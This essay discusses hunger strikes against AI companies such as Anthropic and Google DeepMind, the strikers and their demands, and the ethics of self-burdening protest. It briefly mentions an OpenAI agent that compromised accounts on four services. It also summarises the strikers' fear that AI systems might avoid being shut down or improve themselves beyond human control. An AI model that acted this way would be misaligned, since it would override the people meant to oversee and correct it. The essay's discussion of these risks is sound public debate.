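# Hunger strikes outside AI companies and the ethics of protest at one's own expense

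## Protest at the protester's own expense

A hunger strike is a public refusal to eat, for a set or open-ended period, to press a demand or draw attention to a cause. Blocking an office door delays everyone who wants to go in, whereas a hunger strike beside it seems to burden only the protesters. Prisoners, colonial subjects, asylum seekers and environmental campaigners have all used hunger strikes. Since September 2025, a small number of activists have used them against companies that build artificial intelligence, beginning outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London.

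Hunger strikes are a form of self-burdening protest, in which the main intended burden falls on the protester and not on the target or bystanders. Factory workers who walk out also lose their wages, but they rely on the employer's losses to win the dispute, while a hunger striker relies on their own suffering. Standing for days in the snow outside a ministry would work in much the same way. The Albert Einstein Institution's *198 methods of nonviolent action*, a list by the American scholar Gene Sharp, puts "self-exposure to the elements" directly before the fast.

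A hunger strike can end in death, but it is not usually an attempt at suicide. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991), which gives ethical guidance to physicians who look after strikers, observes that strikers rarely wish to die, though some are prepared to. Strikers want to eat again once their demand is met.

Writers disagree about whether to call hunger strikes peaceful. Landzelius's encyclopedia article *Hunger Strikes* counts nonviolence among the features that all hunger strikes share. Delmas's *The Right to Hunger Strike* (2023), a philosopher's study of hunger strikes in prison, holds that merely refusing to eat is not violent but that wilfully starving oneself is, even though the violence is self-directed. The disagreement is partly about the word, since neither writer thinks the striker attacks anyone else. Delmas's account has the advantage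 of acknowledging the striker's injury, since it is easy to confuse hurting nobody else with doing no harm.

### Where the practice comes from

Early Irish law recognised, and tried to regulate, fasting against a person of high rank to enforce a claim. Arthur explains in a companion article on the Irish strikes that the debtor could concede the claim, begin a fast in return, or let the claimant starve.

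The modern history of the hunger strike starts in prisons. In 1909 Marion Wallace-Dunlop, a Scottish artist jailed in London for stencilling a passage of the Bill of Rights on a wall of the House of Commons, refused food to demand treatment as a political prisoner. *Performances of Death* (Machin, 2024) takes that strike as the model for what followed, describing how the authorities released Wallace-Dunlop after 91 hours, other jailed suffragettes took up the tactic, and the prisons responded with force-feeding. The Metta Center, an American organisation that teaches Gandhian nonviolence, counts about a dozen fasts by Mohandas Gandhi, most of which took place outside prison. In 1981 Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland refused food to regain a status that set them apart from ordinary criminals. Ten died, the first of whom was Bobby Sands.

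### Three kinds of public fast

People who argue about hunger strikes often have different examples in mind, such as Gandhi or Sands, and a judgement that fits one may be badly wrong about the other.

A fast can be an appeal to conscience, meant to get particular people to reconsider what they are doing and change their minds. This was Gandhi's aim in the fasts he undertook as part of satyagraha, his method of nonviolent resistance. According to the Metta Center, Gandhi counted a fast as successful only if it changed people's disposition as well as their behaviour. By that standard, a fast would fail if a company shelved a project only to be rid of an embarrassing protester at its entrance. Gandhi distinguished his own fasts from the suffragette and Irish strikes, which he thought coercive.

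In a time-limited fast for attention, by contrast, the faster names the last day in advance and stops then, whatever the target has done. The faster hopes to be noticed by passers-by, reporters and perhaps the target's own staff. The WMA says that short refusals of food rarely raise ethical problems, whereas prolonged ones risk death or permanent damage. So the announced length matters too, and a long fast with a fixed end may be more dangerous than an open-ended strike that its participants soon abandon.

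An open-ended strike tied to a demand ends only when the target concedes or the striker gives up, collapses or dies. Delmas summarizes its message as "give us what we ask or we will continue starving ourselves". Time adds to the pressure, because each day without an answer makes the next one more dangerous. The old Irish creditor and debtor were both in this position, and the debtor could not simply wait for the matter to pass.

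Sharp's list also names three fasts: the fast of moral pressure, the hunger strike and the satyagrahic fast. The last is the appeal to conscience. The other two do not neatly match the distinction between fixed and open periods, since the list does not define them and people commonly call all of these fasts hunger strikes. Sharp's classification of the fasts is more informative. Lakey (2011) explains in *Browse Methods* that Sharp sorted the methods of nonviolent struggle into protest and persuasion, noncooperation, and intervention. Marches and pickets belong to protest and persuasion, but Sharp classed the fast as intervention, alongside the sit-in. According to the Albert Einstein Institution's *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, methods of intervention pose a more direct and immediate challenge and are harder both to sustain and to withstand.

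That classification is a little hard to reconcile with the idea of a protest that burdens only the protester. Lakey adds that intervention can be coercive, meaning that it prevents opponents from carrying out their policies. A few people fasting on a pavement cannot do that to a technology company. Any pressure they create must come from how its staff, its customers or the public feel about the fast and what they do in response.

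### What the strikers are afraid of

The strikers' case begins with how companies make frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Engineers train these models on large amounts of data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and can only imperfectly check what the models will do in situations the training did not cover. Companies also use AI to speed up their research. The strikers fear that this will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human direction. People might then lose the ability to understand or stop the systems. A system far more capable than its makers, acting on aims they did not intend, could do irreversible damage and, in the worst case, kill everyone. In the strikers' view, competition makes this worse because each company expects its rivals to carry on if it slows down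 alone.

People disagree about how likely any of this is. Some prominent AI researchers and company heads take the danger of extinction seriously. Others think the argument depends on too many uncertain steps, expect people to correct the systems as problems appear, or would prefer campaigners to focus on harms AI is already doing. Estimates rest largely on judgement because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

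Readers can judge a hunger strike without settling that dispute, but their judgment will depend partly on how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten will see the same fast very differently from someone who puts it at one in a million.

### Four tests

Philosophers and lawyers use a few standard questions to judge acts that do harm for the sake of some good, and the same questions apply to protest.

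An act is *proportionate* if the harm it causes is not excessive relative to the good it can be expected to do. Breaking a car window is proportionate if it is done to free a child on a hot day, but not if it is done to fetch an umbrella. The good to weigh for a protest against a feared disaster is the difference the protest can be expected to make, which may be far smaller than the disaster. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, a fast that leaves it at one in ten has prevented nothing, however terrible the catastrophe would be, but a fast that lowered the chance even slightly might have done a great deal of good.

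The *chance of success* is already part of that sum, but it needs separate attention because very large stakes can make people stop asking about it. Someone who queues all night in the rain for tickets that sold out the day before suffers for nothing, however much they want the tickets. The chance of success depends much on what the protester asks for. *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* reports Gandhi's advice against launching a struggle for something as general as "world peace", and says that the demand should be one the opponents are able to grant. Haselwarter, Kuehlmeyer and Wild (2024), in *Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes*, cite a report on a hunger striker who in 2022 wanted British members of Parliament to receive a briefing on climate change, a request that somebody could grant in an afternoon. A single company cannot end a race among several companies,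 but it can leave the race or promise to leave it on conditions.

*Necessity* requires that no less harmful act would have served the same end about as well. A man who has locked himself out may break his own window, but it isn't sensible if the neighbour has a spare key. *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* gives protest organisers a practical version of this rule, advising a group to make every effort at a settlement before it turns to direct action, and to let others see it doing so, because this strengthens its moral position. People can disagree about whether a less harmful act would work about as well. A letter to a company is less harmful than a fast, but it isn't a real alternative if nobody reads it.

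Another consideration is *respect for the target's choice*. A friend who explains why he needs a loan leaves the decision with the person he asks. If he then says he will sleep on that person's doorstep until he gets the money, he is applying pressure, even though he has taken nothing and risks only his own health. Coercion here means constraining someone's choice by a threat or pressure. It need not be wrong. Parents, courts and trade unions all constrain people's choices, often with good reason. Coercion is wrongful when it wrongs the person under pressure, and showing that it does takes a further argument.

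A protest can pass some of these tests and fail others. A fast may do little harm compared with the importance of its cause but be unnecessary because a petition would have worked as well. It may also have no chance of changing anything, even if it leaves the target entirely free to choose.

### The prison and the pavement

Most of the serious writing about hunger strikes concerns prisoners, and its conclusions need adapting before they apply to protests on the street. A prison controls the striker's body, since its officers decide when people eat, whom they see and whether a doctor comes. Haselwarter and colleagues point out that this control brings a legal and moral duty of care. Prison authorities are generally legally responsible for the death or injury of people in their custody, which gives the prisoner's fast much of its force. In *A Weapon of Last Resort*, a shorter essay in Inquest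 that sets out the same argument, Delmas writes that strikers turn their own bodies, which the prison is meant to look after, into a weapon.

A company lacks the control over a hunger striker on the public pavement outside that a prison has over an inmate. It cannot isolate or force-feed the striker, and it has not taken on a jailer's duty to keep them alive. Its staff may still care about the striker's welfare, and the company may also worry about bad publicity. The striker can go home at any time, talk to reporters and choose a trusted doctor.

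Delmas argues that people outside prison don't need a separate right to hunger strike. In a liberal society people may generally do as they like with their own bodies, which includes not eating, and they may also dissent in public. A fast on the street falls under both freedoms. If the police harass people who are fasting in a public square, those people need a right to protest. Prisoners need a more specific right, because prisons punish hunger strikes with solitary confinement and break them by force-feeding, and because the official channels for prisoners' complaints work badly.

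This seems right, and it also shows that appealing to rights settles little outside prison. A right to protest is a reason for others not to stop the protest by force. People have a right to march for a foolish cause, so the right doesn't ensure that a protest is wise, proportionate, or fair to the people it targets.

People who hunger strike in public can also come under pressure. Haselwarter, Wild and Kuehlmeyer (2021), in *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, interviewed nine physicians and paramedics who had dealt with a hunger strike by about 50 asylum seekers on a German city square. Unlike prisoners, the strikers controlled who entered their camp. But the researchers warn that a collective strike in public, surrounded by supporters and volunteers, leaves more room for group pressure, so strikers who are formally free to leave may find it hard to do so. On the fourth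 day the strikers stopped drinking as well as eating. On the eighth the police cleared the camp, which the authorities justified by saying that they could no longer guarantee the strikers' lives and health. Public officials thus claimed a responsibility to keep the strikers alive even though they were not in custody.

The setting also affects whether a hunger strike is necessary. The WMA describes hunger strikes as usually a protest by people who lack other ways of making their demands known. Machin sees their distinctive political role among people whom the state has denied a vote and a voice, but grants that many strikers are neither prisoners nor without citizenship. A citizen on hunger strike outside an AI company can usually vote, publish, lobby and organise, so they cannot simply argue, as a prisoner might, that they have no other means of protest. They have to argue that the other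 means are too slow or too weak for the danger.

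## The hunger strikes against AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Guido Reichstadter was the first person to make that argument by fasting outside an AI company. He stopped eating in September 2025 at the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Three other people also fasted that month, two of them outside Google DeepMind in London and one online from India. Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, and in November Elliot Callender and Sky Parker stopped eating at Anthropic. That makes at least seven fasts by six people.

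Most information about what the strikers consumed comes from their own accounts. Reporters visited several of them, but a short visit cannot confirm what someone eats the rest of the time. Nothing in the coverage suggests that any of them cheated.

### Reichstadter at Anthropic

Reichstadter was 45, a father of two and an experienced protester. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, describes him as the former owner of a jewellery business in Florida who had put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about advanced AI. Before his protest at Anthropic, he had fasted outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County in April 2022 to demand that she declare a climate emergency. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* gives the length of that fast as 14 days. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked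 hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025) gives it as 15 and adds that he felt he could have continued.

Reichstadter had also helped to found Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and on anything more capable. Morgan, who met him some months after the fast, reports in *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) that he had left the group in August 2025 after internal disputes. The fast is therefore better understood as his own decision than as a Stop AI campaign, though some coverage attributes it to the group because he helped to found it.

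Reichstadter's hunger strike began on 1 September. Morgan and The San Francisco Standard both put him outside Anthropic that day, with a folding chair and a chalkboard, and he told the Standard that his last meal was a dinner of chicken and pasta on 31 August. A local news report excerpted in Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* counts Tuesday 9 September as the eighth day, which would mean he started on 2 September, but given the date of his last meal, that Tuesday was his ninth day without food.

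He said that from then on he took only water, electrolytes and vitamins. A week in, he told Business Insider that he felt good. Two days later, the report in Briefly described him hunched in a rollator, a wheeled walking frame with a seat, drinking water that a construction worker from Anthropic's building had given him.

He had also left a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Business Insider reported that the letter reached Amodei's desk, while The San Francisco Standard reported only that Reichstadter handed it to a security guard in the lobby. Both date the delivery to the first day of the protest, but Zhou dates it to 2 September. The later date is plausible because 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday.

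Accounts of the letter's requests differ in emphasis. According to Business Insider, Reichstadter asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the race. Zhou adds that, if Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter wanted him to meet face to face and explain why he felt entitled to put society in danger. The San Francisco Standard lists three demands: to stop endangering lives, to use the company's resources to bring about an international halt, and to have Amodei explain himself. On a quick reading, that list looks like three things Anthropic had to do before Reichstadter would eat.

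Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop its work, but apparently would have ended his fast for a conversation. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. The San Francisco Standard likewise reported that he would continue indefinitely until Amodei agreed to a meeting. The objection that no company would close its main business because of one protester is correct, but it doesn't address his request for an explanation.

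Amodei did not publicly take up either. Reichstadter ended the fast after 30 days, on about 30 September, with a statement attacking both the companies and governments. Morgan reports that he called the governments "corrupt and inept" and accused them of protecting the industry.

### Trazzi and Sheremet at Google DeepMind

Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old from France, began a similar protest outside DeepMind's London headquarters within days. He had studied computer science and AI in Paris and AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had worked as an AI and software engineer before making short videos about AI policy. In an essay based on a conversation during the strike, *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), he says he thought the AI of 2019 was not particularly dangerous but feared that newer models were nearing dangerous capabilities.

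Reichstadter told Wilkins that nobody had coordinated the London protest with him in advance, but Trazzi announced it as an act of support for Reichstadter. The two strikes were therefore organised separately, but the men did not arrive at the same idea by coincidence.

ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* gives 5 September as Trazzi's first day, which agrees with Business Insider's report that he was three days into the fast that weekend. Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, travelled to London to join him. Sheremet appears to have started on 7 or 8 September, since ThePrint says he stopped on 23 September after 16 days, although the San Francisco Standard implied that the two started together.

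Trazzi's strike was by far the shorter of the two. On 11 September, the seventh day by the count used in earlier coverage, he announced on X that he had suspended it because he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop. Reichstadter told a reporter from The San Francisco Standard about the suspension the next day. The fainting is the only medical emergency in the public accounts of the 2025 strikes, and it happened in the shortest of them. One case proves little, but it suggests that the number of days is not a reliable measure of the danger.

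Sheremet continued his fast for twelve more days, on water and electrolytes. The following morning he and Reichstadter spoke by video, encouraged each other and compared tactics. Neither DeepMind nor its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave Trazzi the statement he had asked for. ThePrint reports that Sheremet ended his fast but doesn't give a reason.

### Shadrach's online fast

Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old engineering graduate from Bengaluru, streamed his fast on YouTube, where he also interviewed Reichstadter. In a post headed *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, Shadrach wrote that he would still like to protest outside an AI company but needed someone to solve his visa and funding problems. He reported taking water and electrolytes, and ThePrint reports that he also took magnesium supplements.

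He demanded a treaty between the United States and China to pause AI research. He openly said he wanted attention for both the cause and his channel. Of the hunger strikes, his was the least able to pressure anyone in particular, because he was not fasting outside a company's entrance and the two governments he addressed had no special reason to know about him.

Shadrach started in mid-September and committed to at least 18 days. He was on day 13 when ThePrint interviewed him. When and how he stopped is unclear.

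Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter in San Francisco, told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin her own fast. The table below does not include her because considering a fast is not a hunger strike.

### From company offices to City Hall

The strikes stopped for almost a year. In January 2026 Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary about the London protest. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), he presented the film as his best explanation of why he had protested. Reichstadter kept recruiting people for the cause and, Morgan reports, was awaiting trial over earlier protests at OpenAI.

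In September 2026 Reichstadter began another hunger strike, at San Francisco City Hall instead of outside an AI company. Its exact demand, how long it lasted and how it ended are unclear.

Other activists in the city were also shifting their attention from AI companies to government. Stop AI had held its last public event of 2025 at City Hall. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organisers, describes turning from company executives to the legislators inside that building. Reichstadter no longer belonged to the group, so his fast was not necessarily part of its plan, but it was consistent with that plan. Both were also consistent with the complaint about governments in his closing statement the year before.

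The change matters for judging the protest because elected officials have a duty to listen to the public that a company's chief executive arguably does not. However, a city government has far less control than Anthropic over what Anthropic trains. The city could hold a hearing or pass a resolution, but it could not sign a treaty with China.

### Callender and Parker at Anthropic

Elliot Callender, 22, began fasting outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. His sign read "Stop doing really stupid idea", a play on RSI, short for recursive self-improvement. He had joined demonstrations against Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026).

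Callender was protesting against a danger that Anthropic itself had described. The company had gone public a few days before, and in a securities filing that month it said it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that earlier in the year, Anthropic had acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for people to lose control.

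News reports give inconsistent day counts here too. In articles dated 27 November, TechSpot and Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, reported that Callender was on his third day, while Davis reported that he was on his fifth. The lower number comes from an update Callender posted on day three, 25 November. His post on Thanksgiving, 26 November, called it day four, which confirms the 23 November start.

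Parker joined on the second day for a fast planned to last four days. Several other people came on Thanksgiving and sat with Callender around a table set with empty plates. They did so in solidarity, and counting them as hunger strikers would inflate the numbers.

In the update from day three, Callender said he could go without food for 40 days or more. Ferreira quotes him as saying, "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days". He was counting on the company's concern for its reputation as well as on its staff's feelings.

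By 2 December he was on his tenth day and still fasting, as Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports.

| Striker and place | Dates and length | Main demand | Stated intake | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter, Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 to about 30 September 2025; 30 days | Stop developing frontier AI and help end the race, or explain in person | Water, electrolytes, vitamins | Ended it himself, without the meeting he had asked for |
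| Michaël Trazzi, Google DeepMind, London | 5 to 11 September 2025; seventh day | A conditional pause pledge from Demis Hassabis | No food | Fainted; stopped on the advice of two doctors |
| Denys Sheremet, Google DeepMind, London | 7 or 8 to 23 September 2025; 16 days | Joined Trazzi's protest | Water, electrolytes | Stopped; reason unclear |
| Samuel Shadrach, online from India | From mid-September 2025; at least 13 days | A US–China treaty to pause AI research | Water, electrolytes, magnesium | Unclear |
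| Guido Reichstadter, San Francisco City Hall | September 2026; length unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Elliot Callender, Anthropic, San Francisco | From 23 November 2026 | Stop recursive self-improvement; eight conditions, any one of which ends the strike | No food | Continuing on 2 December, day ten |
| Sky Parker, Anthropic, San Francisco | From 24 November 2026; four days planned | Joined Callender's protest | No food | Planned finish on 27 November; outcome unclear |

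### What they asked for

The strikers broadly agree that they want an international halt to the most dangerous AI work. Reichstadter told Zhou that the world's major powers should agree to prohibit advanced AI. Shadrach asked for a treaty, and Callender's conditions include one. They differ much more over what the company they are protesting should do first.

Reichstadter's first demand was that Anthropic stop whether or not other companies did, and then work on stopping them too. The San Francisco Standard describes Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", as asking for a halt if other companies also paused, but of the two, only Trazzi set that condition. Reichstadter told Business Insider that very limited AI systems could do great things without the same risks, but that the race to general, superhuman systems had to stop.

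A company that accepted this demand would take the full loss immediately, and its rivals might carry on. Anthropic could at least comply in its own work. Reichstadter's demand about the global race was for effort, which is harder to check because almost any company could claim to be doing everything in its power.

Trazzi told Business Insider that he wanted Hassabis to say he would not release any more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. He called this his only ask, and expected that if enough company heads said the same thing in public, a coordinated pause would follow. The summary printed above *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* leaves out the condition and says he is urging a halt to new releases. A reader who saw only the summary would mistake a modest request for a drastic one.

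A company that stops *releasing* models can still train them and use them privately, including for AI research, the use that raises fears of recursive self-improvement. In his written announcement, Trazzi made a stricter demand, asking for a halt to *development* if the other major companies agreed to one. This is what this report means by a conditional pause pledge. The written version is the better guide to his demand because he had time to choose the words.

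The wording of the condition also matters. Suppose each of three leading companies promises to stop if the other two stop. All three could carry on indefinitely without breaking that promise, because no company's condition would be met. A promise to stop once the others *agree* to stop works better, because three such promises are already close to an agreement. Somebody would still have to decide which companies count, what "frontier" covers, when the pause starts and how to detect cheating.

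The pledge would still have had some value. The person asked had the power to give it, and DeepMind could have made it without cancelling a single day's work. It would have been a first step towards a pause. A successful strike would have won a public commitment, though the race would have continued.

Callender's eight demands are the most elaborate. TechSpot makes clear that meeting any one of them would end the protest, whereas Davis presents several in a row, as though Anthropic had to satisfy them all.

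Anthropic could do only two of the eight. It could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could stop all its work on AI and spend at least four-fifths of its money, including what it earns, on lobbying for a treaty between two powers. No company would do the second to end one person's protest, so in practice the protester was offering to stop if Anthropic added the warning.

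Callender specified that the text should explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. It should also include how long researchers have discussed the risk of human extinction, and direct users to an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic would therefore have to publicize a competitor's accident on its own products.

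TechSpot points out that Anthropic had already warned prospective investors of the same possibility in the prospectus for its share offering. The strike asked the company to give customers that warning far more prominently, so the demand is harder to dismiss as asking Anthropic to say something it doesn't believe. Meeting the demand still wouldn't directly slow AI development. Anthropic could end the strike by printing the warning on every product while continuing with recursive self-improvement, which the sign told it to stop.

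Two further conditions depend on governments: the ratification of a treaty halting AI research, development and training, and a decision by California or the federal government to use executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country. Callender also asked Californians to phone the governor's office and press for a special legislative session on the subject, but a session was not a condition for ending the fast.

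### When each strike would stop

Callender's other four conditions for stopping are not demands on anybody. He would stop if he decided his time was better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition, or if someone produced a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions. He would also stop if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health deteriorated past thresholds he had set.

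The first of these lets him stop whenever he chooses, since he is the judge of how to spend his time. The health limits instead commit him, before hunger and exhaustion can affect the decision, to eating at a certain point even if nobody has conceded anything. How much this protects him depends on where he has set the thresholds and whether he keeps to them. It also means that, if he keeps his word, Anthropic does not face a simple choice between giving in and letting him die.

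Reichstadter's strike at Anthropic was closer to the open-ended kind. He set no end date and told reporters he would continue until Amodei met or answered him. He stopped after 30 days, though Amodei had done neither, so his commitment was less absolute than it sounded. The strike was also partly an appeal to conscience, as he seemed to hope that employees would change their minds. He retold to Sheremet the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if ten righteous people can be found there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

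Parker's four-day strike was a simple time-limited fast. Shadrach's commitment is harder to classify. He announced a minimum of 18 days, with no last day and no condition for stopping. He ruled out fasting to death, though he wrote that he might consider it if superintelligence were more likely than not to arrive within a year. A minimum is an odd thing to promise because it gives a striker a reason to continue when stopping would be wiser, unlike a last day or a health limit, which helps him stop on time.

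Trazzi's case shows how a hunger strike can end well. He fainted, listened to two doctors and stopped, even though having a demand, an audience and another striker beside him might have made it awkward to give up.

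## Does bearing the cost oneself settle proportionality?

Reichstadter went without food for 30 days in 2025 and did not get the conversation he had asked for. If a protest group had starved somebody else for a month in the hope of a meeting, hardly anyone would call that proportionate. People hesitate to say the same about Reichstadter because he did it to himself. Behind the hesitation is a short argument:

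1. A proportionality objection is a complaint about harm to people who have not agreed to bear it.
2. A competent hunger striker has agreed to bear the harm of the fast.
3. So there is nobody on whose behalf to object.

The conclusion does not follow, because a fast may harm people other than the striker. Even if it harmed nobody else, the first step would be open to doubt, because it treats proportionality as purely a matter of complaints.

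The second step is easier to grant, because a person of sound mind can knowingly agree to go hungry, though consent can fail, for instance under group pressure. That agreement covers only the person who gives it, so when Parker joined Callender outside Anthropic, each could consent only to their own hunger.

### Narrow and wide proportionality

Most of the theory of proportionality comes from work on self-defence and war, where someone harms one person to protect another. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* distinguishes two ways such an act can do too much harm, depending on who suffers it.

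*Narrow proportionality* limits how much harm may be done to people who are liable to some harm. A person is liable to a harm if, because of how they have acted, inflicting it on them to prevent a threat would not wrong them. The usual example is an attacker. Liability is limited, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates this with a case in which Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can defend herself only with a flamethrower. Angela may be liable to a hard shove but not to death by fire, so Victoria has to put up with the slap.

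*Wide proportionality* limits harm to people who are not liable to it, such as bystanders. They still have their right against harm, and McMahan stresses that only a much greater good can override it, not a slightly greater one. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think diverting it is permissible, but few would think so if it saved only one person by killing another. The wide test is therefore much stricter. A victim may often do an attacker more harm than the attacker threatens, but it is almost never permissible to do a bystander more harm than one prevents.

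Hunger strikers are not liable to starvation, since they have done nothing to lose their right against it. McMahan describes the wide test as protecting someone who retains the right and "has not waived" it. A person who agrees to a harm, as a boxer does by stepping into the ring, has waived the right against it. So harm to a consenting striker falls outside both tests, and to that extent the first step of the argument is correct.

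Bearing the cost oneself does not fully settle proportionality, because both tests concern whether an act wrongs the person it harms. McMahan's essay starts by comparing an act's bad effects with its good ones, and a month of starvation is a bad effect even if the person starving chose it. Jonathan Parry's *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* similarly argues that even if killing an attacker would not wrong him, his life still matters, and a victim who can easily run away should do that instead.

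The same seems true of someone who has waived a right. The striker has no complaint against anyone about the hunger but has still suffered, and it is reasonable to ask what the suffering was for. Someone who tells a striker "you starved for a month and got nothing" is pointing out a loss, and a loss can be excessive even when nobody has a grievance about it.

### What consent does to the reasons

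Parry argues that consent affects proportionality, though not quite in the way the strikers' defenders need. Suppose an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people in it. A rescuer can stop him with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Suppose too that saving five lives is just enough to justify killing one bystander, but four of the five refuse the rescue because they are committed to non-violence. Parry argues that the rescuer may not throw the grenade, because she can no longer count saving those four as a reason to do so, and for moral purposes she would be killing one person to save one.

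Parry calls this the power of prudential exclusion. By refusing a benefit, a competent person can prevent others from citing it to justify what they do. The example closest to a hunger strike is Benny, who volunteers for a medical experiment that will shorten his life by a year and help to cure a disease he does not have. Sally, who is worried about him, locks him in his house so that he misses it. She is right that the experiment is bad for him, but she acts wrongly because Benny knew that and chose to give up the year for other people. Dragging a competent hunger striker off the pavement purely for the striker's own good would be wrong for the same reason.

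But Benny's choice does not exclude reasons that concern other people. Parry illustrates this with two hospital cases. In the first, Bob is dying and refuses a medicine on religious grounds, so a doctor may not pump it into his room as a gas to save him. In the second, Bob has only a bad back, but Dave, in the next bed, will develop a lifelong illness unless he gets the same gas at once. Parry thinks it may be permissible to release it for Dave's sake, although Bob will breathe it too. Bob's refusal excludes his own good from the doctor's reasons, but not Dave's. Likewise, a striker's consent cannot cancel reasons that concern the striker's children or the people inside the building.

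The power also doesn't settle what Benny ought to do. A friend can tell him that a year is too much to give without stopping him from giving it. Seth Lazar objects that a person cannot stop their own life from being valuable to everyone just by saying so. Parry replies that the value may well remain but the person's choice defeats it, just as the owner of a great painting gets to decide what happens to it. Neither of them thinks consent makes the life worth less. If they are right, strikers' consent gives them authority over the sacrifice but doesn't make it any smaller.

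### The self-other asymmetry

People judge self-imposed burdens more leniently for reasons beyond consent. Under common morality, people may give up more for others than they may take from others. Philosophers call this the self-other asymmetry.

Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, quotes an early statement by Michael Slote of the moral asymmetry between oneself and others. Slote noted that someone who passes up a pleasure or doesn't bother to avoid a pain may be irrational or stupid, but has done nothing morally wrong if nobody else is affected. Denying another person the same pleasure for no reason does seem wrong. In Sider's example, Gallant would enjoy a film but stays at home. In a second version, Goofus has a ticket that only Gallant can use, and rips it up out of spite. Gallant misses the film in both versions, but only Goofus has done wrong.

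This is awkward for utilitarians, who judge an act by the total welfare it produces. They could leave the agent's own welfare out of the total, but Sider rejects that because it would *require* people to ignore themselves, so that someone would have to undergo agony to spare a stranger a minor inconvenience. Sider instead compares the options twice, once counting everybody and once counting everybody except the person acting. An act is wrong only if some alternative does better in both comparisons.

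This table applies the rule to protests, using invented units of welfare. It compares each protest with staying at home, which scores zero on both counts.

| Protest | Everyone counted | Everyone except the protester | Verdict on Sider's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: costs the striker 30, gains others 10 | −20 | +10 | Permitted, not required |
| Blockade: costs workers 30, gains others 10 | −20 | −20 | Wrong |
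| Fast: costs the striker 30, gains nobody anything | −30 | 0 | Permitted |
| Fast: costs the striker 30 and family 5, gains nobody anything | −35 | −5 | Wrong |
| Fast: costs the striker 30, gains others 31 | +1 | +31 | Required |

The first two rows show the asymmetry. The two protests have the same total costs and benefits and differ only in who bears the costs. The third and fourth rows matter more for judging real strikes. A pointless fast is permissible as long as it affects nobody else, but even a small uncompensated cost to a family makes it wrong. Whether a strike is permissible therefore depends on its costs to other people, which the argument from consent left out.

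The last row is hard to accept, because under Sider's rule a person would have to go on hunger strike whenever it would help others even slightly more than it would harm the striker. People normally think of great sacrifices, such as donating a kidney or running into a burning building, as admirable but optional (Muñoz 2019, *What We Owe to Ourselves*). Philosophers have also disputed whether Sider's repair works. In *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, Splawn (2001) argues that it fails, and that no theory still recognisable as act-utilitarian could accommodate the asymmetry. In *A Response to Splawn*, Ashford (2001) defends Sider's approach of maximising everyone's welfare except the agent's, but agrees that it misses some common-sense views about self and other.

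The asymmetry is more certain than any theory that explains it. But it is less certain for hunger strikes than for films, because Gallant lost an evening and a striker could lose an organ. Someone could easily accept that people may waste their own evenings and still doubt that they may starve themselves for nothing.

Organising someone else's hunger strike may be harder to justify than going on one. Lange, in *Other-Sacrificing Options*, quotes Douglas Portmore's version of the asymmetry, on which one may not sacrifice another person's greater good for a lesser benefit to third parties "even with her permission". Lange also notes that Slote and Michael Stocker, another early writer on the subject, both denied that consent explains the asymmetry. If they are right, a striker may fast because the loss is the striker's own, and a campaign group that recruits a volunteer cannot claim the same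 justification. That may be too strict, since a volunteer's agreement surely counts for something. But because the group is putting someone else's health at risk, it should at least be able to show that the fast is worth the harm.

### Views that keep the striker's suffering in the calculation

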